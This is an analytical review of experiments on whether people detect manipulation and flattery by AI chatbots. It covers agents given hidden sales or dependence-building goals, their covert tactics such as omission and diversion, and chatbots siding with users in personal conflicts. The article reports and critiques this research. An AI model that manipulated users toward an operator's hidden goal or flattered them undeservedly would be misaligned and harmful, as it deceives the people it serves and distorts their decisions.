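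Shoppers mentioned an ulterior motive more often (16 of the 76 with a manipulative agent) than people with emotional problems did (7 of 78). Sabour and colleagues conclude that the influence was more covert in the emotional conversations. Alternatively, shoppers may have found it easier to think of a motive. The seller obviously gains when a customer buys an overpriced fitness tracker, but it's much harder to say who gains when somebody blames themselves for a quarrel with a friend. Even a user who reasons well about motives could dismiss the idea of manipulation in the second case because they can't think of anyone who would want it.

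Giving the agent a list of tactics may have made shoppers more likely to notice an ulterior motive. Eleven of the 38 people whose agent had the list mentioned one, compared with 5 of the 38 whose agent did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and with groups this small, the true shares could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 45% with the list and from 6% to 27% without it. The agent with the list seldom used the tactics that people associate with swindlers. In the conversations about purchases, 30% of its replies tried to attach pleasant feelings to the product and 23% diverted attention from a drawback, while only 3% created urgency and 4% invented evidence. Shoppers therefore rarely saw the tight deadlines that give away many scam emails, and those who checked the agent's claims would have found few false ones.

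Sabour and colleagues also infer from the helpfulness ratings that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation and considered the manipulative agents just as beneficial as the neutral one. That claim is too strong for the purchases, where significantly fewer people found the agent with tactics helpful than found the neutral agent helpful. Participants could also have noticed the manipulation and still found the agent helpful, just as a customer can know that a shop assistant is on commission and still be grateful for the explanation of how the tracker works.

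### Were some people easier to steer?

If social skill protects users, some participants should have been harder to steer than others. Before the experiment, participants filled in questionnaires on personality, self-esteem, social support, trust in AI and vulnerability to social engineering (being tricked into giving away access or information). The researchers scored each conversation as −1 for a harmful shift, 0 for no change and 1 for a beneficial shift, and looked for traits that predicted the score.

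Shoppers with lower self-esteem did worse, as did people with emotional problems who scored lower on "normative commitment", which the researchers describe as reciprocity and adherence to social norms. Sabour and colleagues also draw conclusions from several weaker results, although these don't reach the usual threshold of P < 0.05. (A P-value is the probability of a link at least this strong if the trait really made no difference.)

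Some of the weaker results changed a good deal between the first version of Sabour and colleagues' paper and a later revision, both based on the same 233 participants. The table gives the P-values from each version.

| Trait | Conversations | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | Purchases | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Trust in AI | Purchases | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Openness to experience | Purchases | 0.07 | 0.15 |
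| Openness to experience | Emotional problems | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Normative commitment | Emotional problems | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Continuance commitment (persistence) | Emotional problems | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Affective commitment (emotional reactivity) | Emotional problems | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Even the two results that are significant in both versions could be due to chance. Besides the type of agent, the revised analysis included 27 factors for each kind of conversation, or 54 in all. Chance alone would make two or three of them significant on average, and two were. Neither would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The result for normative commitment is also odd because people who scored higher on it made better choices, even though it comes from a questionnaire meant to measure vulnerability.

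The analysis estimates one effect for each trait across all three agents, including the neutral one, so it doesn't quite address manipulation. People with low self-esteem may have made worse choices whichever agent they talked to. To show that they were easier to manipulate, the researchers would have had to test whether self-esteem mattered more with the manipulative agents than with the neutral one.

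Several plausible traits had no detectable effect. Trusting people did no worse than others, and neither did extroverted or agreeable people, whom an earlier study found more vulnerable to phishing. People who were more confident in their first choice were no harder to steer away from it, which fits the finding that confidence is a poor guide to skill at detecting human lies. With only about 40 people per agent in each half, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

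The questionnaires didn't include a test of theory of mind or emotional intelligence, so the experiment can't show whether people who read others well resist manipulation better. The trait analysis is also about people's choices, and the traits that help someone spot a hidden motive might differ from those that help them stick to a good decision.

### Asking people directly

A larger experiment, reported in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), did ask participants whether the chatbot had manipulated them. It recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, nearly three-quarters of whom used AI frequently or daily. Each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. Those who picked the investing question rated the statement that putting in more money generally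 pays off, even when the investment is risky. Participants then discussed their question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again.

The experiment used six versions of the chatbot. Four had a hidden incentive and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Two of these had a harmful incentive, such as making a lonely user dependent on the chatbot, and the other two had an incentive meant to benefit the user. In each pair, one version also drew on the participant's personal profile. The remaining two versions had no hidden incentive.

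After the conversation, every participant rated from 1 to 7 how manipulative the chatbot had been. Shen and colleagues told participants that this meant having a hidden incentive and pushing the user toward it. Participants also rated whether the chatbot had good intentions and whether it had pushed them toward a harmful decision. People who had talked to an ordinary chatbot answered the same questions, so comparing the groups could separate real detection from general suspicion. However, Shen and colleagues focus on how far beliefs moved, and the main text of their paper gives no results for the manipulation rating. They have made their dataset available, so others may be able to make the comparison.

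A direct question about hidden incentives may also lead someone who never thought about the chatbot's motives to wonder about them and remember the conversation differently. The rating would show whether people can recognise manipulation once prompted, while the open comments that Sabour and colleagues collected are closer to what people notice by themselves. A study of everyday detection needs both, with the open question first.

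### How far beliefs moved

The participants' ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, and those of another 115 people who talked to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash changed by 15.8 points. These figures are weak evidence of manipulation because they ignore the direction of the change and combine all six versions of the chatbot. If one person moves from 40 to 60 and another from 60 to 40, the average change by this measure is 20 points, even though the group's average rating hasn't changed. Part of the change may also come from people placing a slider slightly differently the second time. The effect size in the paper, 0.148 standard deviations, implies a net movement of only about 3 points. That number doesn't measure the effect of manipulation either, because the chatbots with harmful and beneficial incentives were pushing people in different directions.

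The odds that a participant moved toward the harmful belief were about twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful incentive as when it did not. For example, if 40% would have moved that way without the incentive, doubling the odds would raise the share to about 57%.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether AI models could predict how much each person's belief would change. They gave four models each conversation and the person's first belief rating, and asked them to estimate the second. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, so the conversations contained some clues about whose beliefs would change. But the predictions were poor in absolute terms. Always predicting no change would have been off by 15.7 points on average, while the best model, GPT-4o, was off by 14.3 and the other three by 15.6 to 16.6.

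Adding the participants' profiles made little difference. The profiles covered age, education, personality, moral values, life goals and attitudes to AI. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and only one of the four models, DeepSeek-V3.1, improved noticeably (from 0.384 to 0.424). This result doesn't support the idea that a standard personality profile shows who is easy to influence, but the models may have been bad at using the profiles, which also contained no test of social skill.

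### Manipulative wording is a poor guide to its effect

Shen and colleagues found little sign that the conversations that shifted participants' beliefs most were also the most obviously manipulative. They applied four existing methods for having an AI model label persuasion or manipulation in a text to all 1,035 conversations, and compared the labels with the size of each participant's belief shift. The labels for manipulation and untruthfulness were practically unrelated to belief shift, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. Only a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was had a reliable correlation with it, which was weak at 0.14.

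Poor measurement may partly explain the lack of a link. When two trained people labelled the tactics in 98 turns of conversation, they chose the same label only 55% of the time. The AI-generated labels probably contain many errors too, and errors in either measure can hide a real relationship. The belief shifts also include those of people who changed their minds for good reasons. The study shows that counting the tactics in a transcript, at least with current methods, won't reveal how much the user's beliefs shifted, but it doesn't show that manipulative tactics are ineffective.

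The same two raters did much better when they looked for the chatbot's goal. They read 17 full conversations and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly the chatbot pursued a hidden incentive. The manipulative versions averaged 4.5 and the ordinary ones 1.4, with almost no overlap. The two raters agreed on the score for about three-quarters of the conversations. The conversations therefore contained enough evidence for someone looking for a goal to find one. Ordinary users would probably do worse, because the raters had training and were judging somebody else's conversation without needing advice. Still, the results suggest that looking for the chatbot's goal may be more useful than trying to name each trick.

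Akbulut and colleagues found a similar gap between tactics and their effects in the largest of these studies. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In one version, the researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the covert goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive participants or make things up. The second version resembles the headphone shop's chatbot in the first section. A comparison group received only one-sided information cards and didn't talk to the model.

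The researchers counted how often the model used manipulative techniques and separately measured its effects on participants' beliefs and behaviour. Participants rated their beliefs and could commit to an action, first in principle and then with money. These tasks are closer to real life than the imaginary purchases in the study by Sabour and colleagues. Talking to the model could change both beliefs and behaviour, and the results differed between topics and countries. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it influenced people.

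One possible reason is that a model that uses fewer tricks may argue better. Google DeepMind (2026), where the research took place, cautions that behaviour in a controlled experiment doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. That applies to whether people notice manipulation as well as to whether it influences them. People in an experiment may trust a chatbot because they assume the researchers have checked it, or they may be more watchful than usual because they know someone is studying them.

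### Noticing and resisting

The experiment by Sabour and colleagues offers a rough test of whether noticing manipulation helps people escape it. More than twice as many shoppers mentioned an ulterior motive when the agent had a list of tactics, but harmful shifts were about equally common with and without the list, so at first sight noticing made no difference.

The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. If everyone who mentioned an ulterior motive had noticed in time and then chosen as people with the neutral agent did, about 55% of the conversations with the list would have ended in a harmful shift, based on the rate without the list. The actual figure was 60%, and chance could easily explain that difference with 114 conversations per group. The results are therefore consistent with noticing protecting people completely or not at all. A better test would compare the choices of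 people who noticed with those of people who didn't. It would also record when they became suspicious, since a shopper who becomes suspicious after choosing the overpriced tracker has noticed too late.

Participants also talked to the same agent about three different problems, which gave them three chances to notice any manipulation. If many had noticed it and begun to discount the agent's advice, they should have made better choices in the later conversations than in the first. The order made no difference for purchases, and for emotional problems people tended to make worse choices as they went on, though this could be due to chance (P = 0.06). This evidence is indirect because the analysis combined the neutral agent with the manipulative ones, but there is no sign that people learned to distrust the agent over a few conversations.

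## Why do the signs people read in each other mislead them about an AI?

People judge one another partly by manner. They read warmth as goodwill, hesitation as doubt, and an apology as regret. A chatbot can produce all of these signs whatever its objective is, so even a user who reads them well may learn nothing about whether the chatbot is being manipulative. Psychologists have a model that separates the quality of the signs from the skill of the person reading them.

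### From signs to a verdict

The psychologist Egon Brunswik devised the lens model in the mid-twentieth century to describe how people judge things they can't observe directly. Researchers have since used it in work on medical diagnosis, first impressions and autism.

Suppose Maria cancels lunch with a colleague and wonders whether he is annoyed. His annoyance is a hidden state, but it produces cues she can observe, such as a short or slow reply. No cue is conclusive, since a busy colleague also writes short replies. Maria weighs the cues and combines them into a judgment. In a diagram of the model, lines fan out from the hidden state to the cues and meet again at the judgment, like light passing through a lens.

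Maria can fail to tell annoyed colleagues from busy ones for two reasons. The two groups may write in exactly the same way, which leaves her no cue to use. Or annoyed colleagues may take longer to reply, but she misses this cue because she looks only at the length of the reply.

To measure this, researchers collect many cases in which they know the truth. They work out which weighting of the cues best predicts the hidden state, and separately which weighting best predicts the judge's verdicts. The lens model equation then breaks the judge's accuracy into parts:

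rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| rₐ | Achievement | Correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth |
| Rₑ | Validity | How well the cues, at their best weighting, predict the truth |
| Rₛ | Consistency | How well a fixed weighting of the cues predicts the judge's verdicts |
| G | Matching | How closely the judge's weighting agrees with the best one |
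| C | Unmodelled agreement | Agreement between verdicts and truth that the measured cues don't explain, for example because the judge used a cue the researchers left out |

Suppose a skilled judge with a consistency of 0.9 reads chats in which the cues have a validity of 0.3. She weighs the cues perfectly, so G is 1, and there is no unmodelled agreement, so C is 0 and the second term of the equation is zero. Her achievement is 1 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. If half the chats are manipulative and she flags half of all the chats, she is right 63.5% of the time. A careless judge with a consistency of 0.5 has an achievement of 0.15 and is right 57.5% of the time.

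If the validity falls to 0, the skilled judge's achievement is 0 × 0.9 = 0. The careless judge's is also 0, so both are right half the time. The skilled judge still responds to the same cues in the same way, but the cues no longer depend on what she is trying to find out, so her skill doesn't help. Researchers who compared the two judges on these chats would find that skill made no difference, even though the skilled judge is much better when the cues are informative.

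### Why a chatbot's manner reveals so little

Even with human liars, manner is a poor guide to deception. Bond and DePaulo found 54% accuracy across experiments, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.08 between people's judgments and whether the speaker was lying. But there is some reason to expect a link between manner and deception in humans, because the person who wants to deceive is also the person whose voice might shake.

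A chatbot's manner and its objective can come from separate instructions. The operator (the company or person who sets up the chatbot) can tell it to be friendly and to sell the blue headphones, or only to be friendly. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the neutral and manipulative agents were all GPT-4o and differed only in their instructions. A user who tries to work out what a shop's sales chatbot feels is studying the wrong party, because the motive belongs to the shop, which never appears in the conversation.

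Hesitation is also less informative in a chatbot than in a person. Mahmud Omar, a research scientist at Mount Sinai Medical Center, said in Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support* that an unsure doctor pauses, hedges or orders another test, whereas a language model gives wrong medical advice as confidently as correct advice. This is an expert's remark rather than a measurement, and it is too sweeping, because chatbots sometimes hedge. But an operator can instruct a chatbot to hedge as easily as to sound confident, so hedging isn't necessarily a sign of honesty.

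A sensitive reply from an AI doesn't prove goodwill, because language models are good at identifying what people feel and what comforts them. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave five ability tests to six models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. One question is whether a man whose unpleasant supervisor leaves is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Others are about what to do when a colleague is in tears because he has lost his job. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

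The comparison is rough. The human scores came from the studies that first validated the tests, and most of the participants were students. The questions for several of the tests are also available online, so the models may have been trained on them. But ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests that proved about as difficult as the originals across studies with 467 people in total, and recall can't easily explain that result. The models date from the winter of 2024–25, and newer ones may do better.

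These tests measure the knowledge an adviser needs to write a comforting message, though choosing the right answer in a test is not the same as handling a distressed person over a long conversation. An operator can use such messages to console people or to sell to them.

Warmth could even be a sign of manipulation, because a manipulator has a reason to be charming. If manipulative chats were slightly warmer than honest ones, a user who took warmth as evidence of goodwill would be reading it backwards. In the lens equation, G would be −1. If warmth had a validity of 0.3, the skilled judge's achievement would fall to −0.27 and she would be right only 36.5% of the time. The careless judge would be right 42.5% of the time, because he would apply the mistaken rule less consistently. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how a socially perceptive user could do worse than an inattentive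 one. Baker and colleagues suspected something similar when they found that emotionally intelligent people felt more sympathy for lying relatives.

### Telling teammates from machines

The best evidence that people use the wrong cues concerns a different judgement, whether a speaker is an AI at all. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put 786 people into teams of three that worked by text chat. The teams wrote creatively, discussed an ethical dilemma or ranked items for survival. Some teams were all human, while others included one or two undisclosed AI agents. Afterwards, each participant labelled both teammates as human, AI or "not sure", which produced 1,572 judgements.

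Participants labelled 32% of the AI agents as AI, but also 28% of the humans. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.12, and the range of plausible values just includes zero. They did rate the AI agents as slightly less human than the humans on average (5.1 against 5.4), but the difference was far too small to help anyone tell whether a particular teammate was an AI.

The conversations contained enough information to tell AI teammates from human ones, since Yan and colleagues report that a computer could classify them very accurately from their conversational behaviour. Participants relied on other cues, and were more likely to suspect teammates who replied quickly or wrote in a less conversational style. Their comments also mentioned repetition and scripted-sounding messages. These impressions were only weakly related to which teammates were actually AIs.

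In lens-model terms, validity was high and matching was poor. If validity and consistency are both 0.9 but matching is only 0.1, achievement is 0.08, the same as for spoken lies. The participants were probably less consistent than that, because even the cues they seemed to use predicted their verdicts poorly. The paper's title therefore needs a qualification. The signals people rely on no longer predict the speaker's identity, but others do, and a person or program that used those could do much better.

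People can read an agent's tone correctly and still not recognise it as AI. In another part of the experiment, the researchers made some AI agents supportive and others contrarian. Participants noticed the difference, rating the supportive agents 5.8 out of 7 for supportiveness on average and the contrarian ones 4.5, but they were no better than chance at recognising either kind as AI. They also trusted the supportive agents more (5.6 against 4.9), and this gap was more than twice the gap in trust between humans and AI agents overall. Whoever set an agent's tone therefore had considerable control over how much people trusted it.

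Yan and colleagues also conclude that nearly everyone was equally bad at the task, because individual scores clustered around zero and were unrelated to personality, education or knowledge of AI. Their data can't support so strong a claim. Each participant judged only two teammates, so an individual score is almost entirely luck, which would hide most links with other traits. Participants in all-human teams had no AI to detect, and those with two AI teammates had no human to misidentify. The experiment also used personality questionnaires rather than a test of theory of mind, so it leaves open whether people who reason well about other minds would have done better.

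The experiment didn't involve hidden objectives either, and the cues that reveal a machine may be useless for revealing a motive.

### A friendly health assistant

People who know they are dealing with an AI tend to be a little wary of it. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played economic games for money, some of them against ChatGPT, which made decisions on behalf of another participant. In a game that involved trust, players trusted the other side 74% of the time when a human was deciding and 62% when ChatGPT was. Players who couldn't tell which was deciding behaved much as they did with a human.

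A friendly manner may reduce this wariness. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try an AI health assistant that gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. According to Digital Trends, some participants got a warm version that made small talk, remembered details and displayed its replies gradually, as if somebody were typing. Others got a flat version with instant, impersonal replies.

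People trusted the warm version of the assistant more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weakening of the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. Friendly conversation made the assistant seem less mechanical, and people who saw it that way trusted it more. The heuristic is crude, but it had been giving users some protection against bad advice.

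The effect of warmth on trust is better established than this explanation for it. The researchers assigned the warm and flat versions at random, so they can attribute the difference in trust to the assistant's style. They didn't assign people's beliefs about machines, so something else could have changed both those beliefs and the trust. Liao and Sundar's earlier conference abstract about the same experiment emphasised a different mechanism, social presence, roughly the feeling of being with another person. Both mechanisms could be at work, but the change in emphasis is a reason for caution.

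It's also unclear how far warmth affected belief in the claims themselves. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), Penn State University's account of the research, reports that people found the information more credible when it came from the warm version. A Russian newspaper report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), adds that warmth did not make the assistant seem more accurate or objective. If both accounts are right, people found the advice more credible without thinking the assistant was more accurate, much as buyers can be swayed by a charming salesperson.

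The assistant looked more responsive than it was, because participants chose a question from a prepared list and the conversation followed a script. This ensured that everyone saw comparable material. Outside the laboratory, however, a chatbot can adapt its warmth to the user over weeks, and the user can challenge a strange claim about ginger, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

### Checking the claim instead of the tone

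Liao and Sundar also tested whether a way to verify the information would help. They divided participants into four groups. The first had no verification option, and the second saw only a cue. McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, but Век describes it as a verification button that didn't work. The third group had to click a button to check the information before continuing, and the fourth could choose whether to check.

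The cue alone made almost no difference. Trust fell only among people who carried out the check. Of the 122 who had a choice, 61 carried it out.

People who choose to check may already have doubts, so their lower trust might reflect those doubts as well as the check. The compulsory group is a fairer test because the people who had to click were chosen at random. But it's unsurprising that people trust an assistant less after finding that its claim lacks support. The experiment can't show whether checking makes people more discerning, because all the information to be checked was false, just as all of Hart's emails were scams. A good verification tool should also raise trust in true advice, or at least not lower it.

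Verification helps because users can rely on evidence from outside the conversation instead of the assistant's manner, but that evidence has to come from a source that isn't also swayed by manner. A user who asks a second chatbot to check the first may get another judgement based on tone. Live Science describes a study that tested 20 language models on false medical claims. The models accepted about 9% of the claims in casual language, but 46% when similar false claims were written in the formal style of a hospital discharge note. Omar, who took part in the research, said that models judge whether a claim sounds like something a trustworthy source would say.

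Even a perfect fact-checker would miss manipulation by omission, such as the headphone chatbot's silence about the poor battery.

### The signs that remain in the advice

Users may still find signs of manipulation in a chatbot's advice, though not in its tone. An operator can change the tone without losing anything, but a chatbot that is supposed to steer people has to do so somewhere in its advice. If the headphone shop removed all the bias from its recommendations, it would lose the extra sales the bias was meant to produce.

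Suppose a customer says she needs headphones with a long battery life. The chatbot ignores this and recommends the blue pair. It describes the faults of every pair except the blue one. When she asks about the battery, it talks about the sound, and when she hesitates, it says the offer ends tonight. These signs of manipulation are the same whether the chatbot's voice is warm or flat.

A user who attends to the content of an AI's advice can detect manipulation well even if the AI's tone is useless as a cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tone has a validity of 0 and content has a validity of 0.6. The two cues are unrelated, there is no unmodelled agreement, and the user's consistency is 0.9 throughout. Half the chats are manipulative, and the user flags half. The user's accuracy then depends on how much weight they give each cue.

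| What the user relies on | Matching (G) | Achievement | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone only | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Tone three times as much as content | 0.32 | 0.17 | 59% |
| Tone and content equally | 0.71 | 0.38 | 69% |
| Content only | 1 | 0.54 | 77% |

The user is equally consistent in every row and improves only by looking at something else. A person who reads tone very well and relies on it heavily could therefore do worse than a less sensitive person who pays attention to the advice.

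Some evidence suggests that content is informative. Shen and colleagues had two trained raters read whole conversations looking for a hidden incentive, and the raters separated the manipulative chatbots from the ordinary ones almost perfectly. The evidence from Dvorak and colleagues is less direct. They asked 647 people to tell ChatGPT's decisions in the economic games from human ones, and the participants could do so only when they also saw the written justifications for the decisions. But these participants were identifying an AI rather than detecting manipulation, and they may have recognised ChatGPT's writing style instead of its reasoning.

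Asking who benefits from the advice can shift attention from its tone to its content. It prompts the customer to think about the shop behind the chatbot, and then about what the shop would prefer her not to know. As with scam emails, this takes reasoning about motives, so any protection that social skill gives is more likely to come from that reasoning than from sensitivity to emotion. This is an inference from how the cues work, and it still needs a direct test.

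Asking who benefits can also mislead users, because honest chatbots give bad advice too. One might overlook the customer's need for a long battery life, or recommend the blue pair because it has misread a review. A user who asks who benefits could mistake an ordinary error for a sales ploy, and so raise more false alarms as well as more correct ones.

Some signs in the content are also easier to use than others. Urgency is easy to recognise, but the agents in Sabour and colleagues' experiment seldom created it. Only about 15% of the people who talked to a manipulative agent mentioned an ulterior motive. Omissions may be more common and are much harder to notice, because the user has to know what an impartial adviser would have included. For example, someone who has never owned wireless headphones may not think to ask about the battery.

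Some steering is almost impossible to detect in a single conversation. If the blue and red headphones suit a customer equally well, a chatbot that always favours the blue pair still gives her reasonable advice. To detect the bias, she would have to compare the recommendations it gave hundreds of customers, but she can see only her own chat.

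## Can users tell when an AI flatters them about a quarrel?

Someone who asks an AI about a quarrel can test the advice by imagining how the other person would react to it, which a headphone shopper can't do. Predicting reactions is a social skill, so users with better social skills might be better at noticing this kind of flattery. No study seems to have tested this directly. Researchers have shown that chatbots side with users more often than other people do, that users like this, and that it affects how willing they are to make up.

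An AI needs no hidden objective to flatter someone about a quarrel, and it hears only one side of the story.

### Pans in the sink

Suppose Adam tells a chatbot that his flatmate Nina sent him a snotty text about the kitchen after he worked a twelve-hour shift. He told her to stop policing him, and now she isn't speaking to him. He asks if he was wrong. The chatbot says it makes sense to protect his space after such an exhausting day, and suggests calmly telling Nina that he won't be monitored in his own home.

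Nina would tell the story differently.

| | Adam's account | Nina's account | Does Adam know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Snotty | Her third polite request that week | Yes |
| The pans | Not mentioned | In the sink since Monday | Yes |
| The rota | Not mentioned | They agreed on one, and she has done his last two turns | Yes |
| The weekend | Not mentioned | Her parents are coming to stay | No |

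The chatbot's reply contains no false statement and never says outright that Adam was right. He can see its weakness by imagining Nina reading the message it suggests. She would probably say that she had asked three times and done his washing-up twice, and he would have no answer, so advice that was supposed to end the quarrel would start another. If he washed the pans and apologised for the text, she might well accept his apology.

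The test of the advice is whether Nina could point to something it ignores. Her anger alone wouldn't prove that the advice was bad, because she might also be angry if she owed Adam rent and he fairly asked for it. Adam can work out most of what she would point to from what he already knows, but he can't guess that her parents are coming.

Adam also can't tell from his prediction why the advice is poor. A sensible friend who heard only his version might have sided with him too. To recognise flattery, Adam has to notice that the chatbot accepted a one-sided story without asking what Nina would say.

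### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 language models with human advisers and uses the term social sycophancy for affirming users themselves, including their actions and self-image. A model can do this while disagreeing with what the user says, as when a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you".

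The researchers gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. Among replies that took a clear position on what the user had done, 39% of the human ones endorsed it, compared with 77% to 94% of the models'. The paper describes the average gap as 48%, but this is a difference in percentage points, and the models on average endorsed users more than twice as often as people did.

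However, the researchers left out replies that took no clear position, which were the majority. Among all replies, about 12% of the human ones explicitly endorsed the user, compared with 11% to 40% of each model's, according to the tables in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. Most models still endorsed users more often than people did, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how one treats replies that simply answer the question.

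The models also judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the community had blamed, but the models cleared the writer in 51% of them on average. Being cleared should therefore give a user little comfort. Suppose half of all users are in the wrong, and an AI clears everyone who is in the right and 51% of those who aren't. Being cleared then raises the chance that a user is in the right only from 50% to 66%.

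The 51% figure may reflect poor judgement as well as flattery, since tossing a coin would also clear half of the writers. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a stricter test, which presents a model with the same conflict from each side and counts the model as sycophantic if it clears both. Coin tosses would clear both sides a quarter of the time, but a model that clears both much more often is probably siding with whoever is asking.

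It's also debatable which humans make a fair comparison. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) accepts that the experiments show a causal effect on users but says that questions of method and interpretation remain. Cheng and colleagues replied that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play, and that any single baseline is imperfect. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the conflict. Adam's friends might be kinder or franker with him than strangers would be, and the researchers say this is an open question.

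### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read one AI-written reply. In one scenario, a mother and her 16-year-old daughter are staying with the mother's sister. The sister is running late and asks the girl to make dinner. When the girl refuses, the sister gets angry, and the mother tells her she is delusional. Reddit users had blamed the mother. Some participants read a reply that took the mother's side, while others read one that agreed with the Reddit users.

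In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the flattering AI than with the critical one.

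| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received flattery, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

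These differences don't show how much harm flattery does by itself, because the researchers compared the flattering AI with one that condemned the user. Criticism may have made people more apologetic, flattery may have made them less so, or both may have happened. The researchers left out a neutral AI because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, the researchers had asked for conflicts in which either side might have a case, and nobody had judged who was at fault, so some participants who came away feeling they were right may have been correct.

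The AI's verdict on the quarrel affected how right people felt and how willing they were to apologise, but a friendly tone made no detectable difference. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, by contrast, a warm manner increased trust in a health assistant. People trusted the reply less when it was labelled as AI-written than when they thought a human had written it, but it influenced them about as much.

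### Do users notice?

Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones and were more willing to use the flattering AI again. Both reactions would be reasonable if participants thought the AI was right, so these results can't show whether they noticed the flattery.

Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the university's account of the research, reports that people called the flattering and critical AIs objective at the same rate, and suggests that they couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable. The preprint's evidence for this is thin. After the live chat, participants wrote a few sentences about the AI, and 7% of those with the flattering version and 8% of those with the critical version described it as objective or unbiased. More than nine in ten didn't mention whether it was objective. Each person also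 saw only one of the AIs, so they couldn't compare the two.

Neutral-sounding language may help hide flattery. In one test case, a man had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. A model told him that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. A reader who expects flattery to be effusive could easily mistake this for analysis.

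People seem able to recognise flattery when researchers ask them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants who rated chatbot conversations gave higher sycophancy scores to a chatbot that researchers had instructed to be highly sycophantic. But chatbots that scored higher for sycophancy also came across as more empathetic, so a user who values empathy might mistake flattery for understanding.

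Some users can tell when an AI is flattering them and prefer the flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These participants were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say theirs gave the most objective advice.

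Users can easily tell when an AI agrees with them, but they have much more trouble telling when they don't deserve it. The best evidence of this concerns politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026), the researchers instructed some chatbots to affirm participants' views on subjects such as gun control and others to question them. People saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased, although both were following instructions to lean one way. They seem to have judged bias partly by whether the chatbot agreed with them. If people do the same in a quarrel, they will be more suspicious of a chatbot that questions their account than of one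 that takes their side.

The affirming chatbots also made people's opinions more extreme and more certain. In a third experiment that separated praise from information, this effect came mainly from a one-sided choice of facts, while praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Someone on guard against compliments could therefore miss the selective use of facts that shifts their opinion. The work was still a preprint in January 2026, and it needs to be repeated with personal conflicts, where the user supplies most of the facts.

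### Would seeing the other side help?

People who are good at perspective-taking should be better at spotting what the AI's advice leaves out. They can imagine Nina's account, predict her reply and see that the AI has considered neither. This is a hypothesis, since no study seems to have measured perspective-taking and then tested whether it affects how people respond to flattery or whether they notice it.

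Cheng and colleagues tested whether the effect of flattery varied with age, gender, personality, attitudes to AI or experience with it. Only a positive attitude to AI reliably changed the effect on people's judgments of the conflict. Participants with this attitude felt more in the right after flattery in the first experiment, but the live chats didn't confirm this. None of these traits is a measure of social skill. The evidence is also weaker than the researchers' conclusion that almost anyone can be susceptible, because the personality questionnaire had only ten questions for five traits, and a measure that crude can easily miss a real difference.

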